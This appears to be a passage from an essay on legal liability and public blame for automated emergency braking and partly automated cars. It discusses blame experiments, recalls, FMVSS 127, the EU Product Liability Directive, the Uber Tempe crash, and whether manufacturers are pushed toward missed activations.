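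Awad and Levine worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when both driver and car have failed, so they suggest that national safety rules may be needed. *Anti-Human Bias* (2022), a law review article, describes a "fumble bias" in how people assign liability after control passes between a machine and a human. It reports an experiment suggesting that teaching people about such handovers might partly correct the bias. Judges could explain handovers in their instructions to juries, which would be a more modest remedy than national rules, although the article calls for more research first.

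#### Recalls and new rules

If a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, an American manufacturer has to recall and fix every affected car, and nobody has to divide the blame for a particular crash first. In 2021 Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars after a software update led to false collision warnings and could make the emergency brakes come on without cause. Needless braking also prompted the investigations into Honda cars and Freightliner lorries.

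Safety standards can make it easy to prove that a system failed to activate when it should have. Once FMVSS 127 applies, a car that touches the obstacle in the required tests violates the standard, and its manufacturer cannot blame an inattentive driver. Outside the test conditions, a claimant still has to show that the system should have worked.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier to win. It treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

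The malfunction rule helps victims of false activations more than victims of missed ones. A car that brakes hard on an empty road has obviously malfunctioned, whereas one that hits a pedestrian at night may have faced a situation beyond its limits. The presumption about safety rules partly offsets this, because the EU requires AEB and sets tests for it.

#### Responsibility without control

The law may require drivers to do more than they can. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, point out that drivers of partly automated cars have less control but remain legally responsible, and that manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility. In their simulator, 24 people supervised a car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. They had been told beforehand that the system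 might fail and that they had to intervene.

A similar instruction in an owner's manual would help a manufacturer's defence without making drivers better at noticing a silent failure. George and colleagues favour designs under "meaningful human control", in which the car responds to people's reasons for acting and responsibility can be traced to at least one person. Naming the driver in a manual would formally satisfy the second condition, even if the driver had no realistic chance to prevent the crash.

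### Do manufacturers have a reason to prefer missed activations?

The blame ratings suggest that they do. In the second experiment, participants gave the car or its manufacturer 78 points for a death caused by a bad intervention and 49 for one caused by a missed intervention. Suppose a company wants the lowest blame total and can set its system to cause either two deaths by acting or three by failing to act. The first setting totals 156 points (2 × 78) and the second 147 (3 × 49), so the company would choose the second, which kills one more person.

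The same ratings do not discourage companies from fitting such systems. When Hank drove an ordinary car and failed to swerve, participants still gave the car or its manufacturer 36 points, or 3,600 over 100 such cases. If software prevents half of the deaths, the other 50 bring 2,450 points, 1,150 fewer. The software would have to kill about 15 people by intervening wrongly before the company was worse off. In 2016 carmakers promised to fit AEB to nearly all their new American vehicles, which is consistent with this.

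These calculations assume that costs rise in proportion to blame, which is doubtful after the Florida verdict. They also use the online workers' ratings. If the general population blames a car almost as much as its driver for failing to act, as the fifth experiment suggests, the incentive to hold back is weaker than calculated.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Uber had also stopped its own system from braking hard in an emergency, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the backup driver to intervene. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The backup driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

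The Uber crash closely fits the pattern, because the company suppressed the intervention to avoid false activations and the human operator took the criminal blame. But the car was a test vehicle rather than one on sale, and Uber gave the car's behaviour, not the company's liability, as its reason for suppressing the intervention.

*Vision Zero* reported that manufacturers of ordinary cars also tune automatic emergency braking (AEB) to avoid false activations, but fear of blame is only one possible explanation. Needless braking is dangerous, so a company that cared only about safety might choose a similar setting.

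Safety ratings and standards create the opposite incentive by penalising late braking. Researchers could separate the effect of liability from these pressures by comparing how the same car model is set up in countries with different liability rules, or by examining companies' records of how they chose their thresholds. Without such evidence, the liability incentive is plausible but unproven.

Awad and Levine suggest that drivers might also learn to shift blame to the machine, for example by not correcting a mistaken override. Such a driver would not cancel a soft intervention even when they could see it was wrong, so being able to cancel it would protect nobody.
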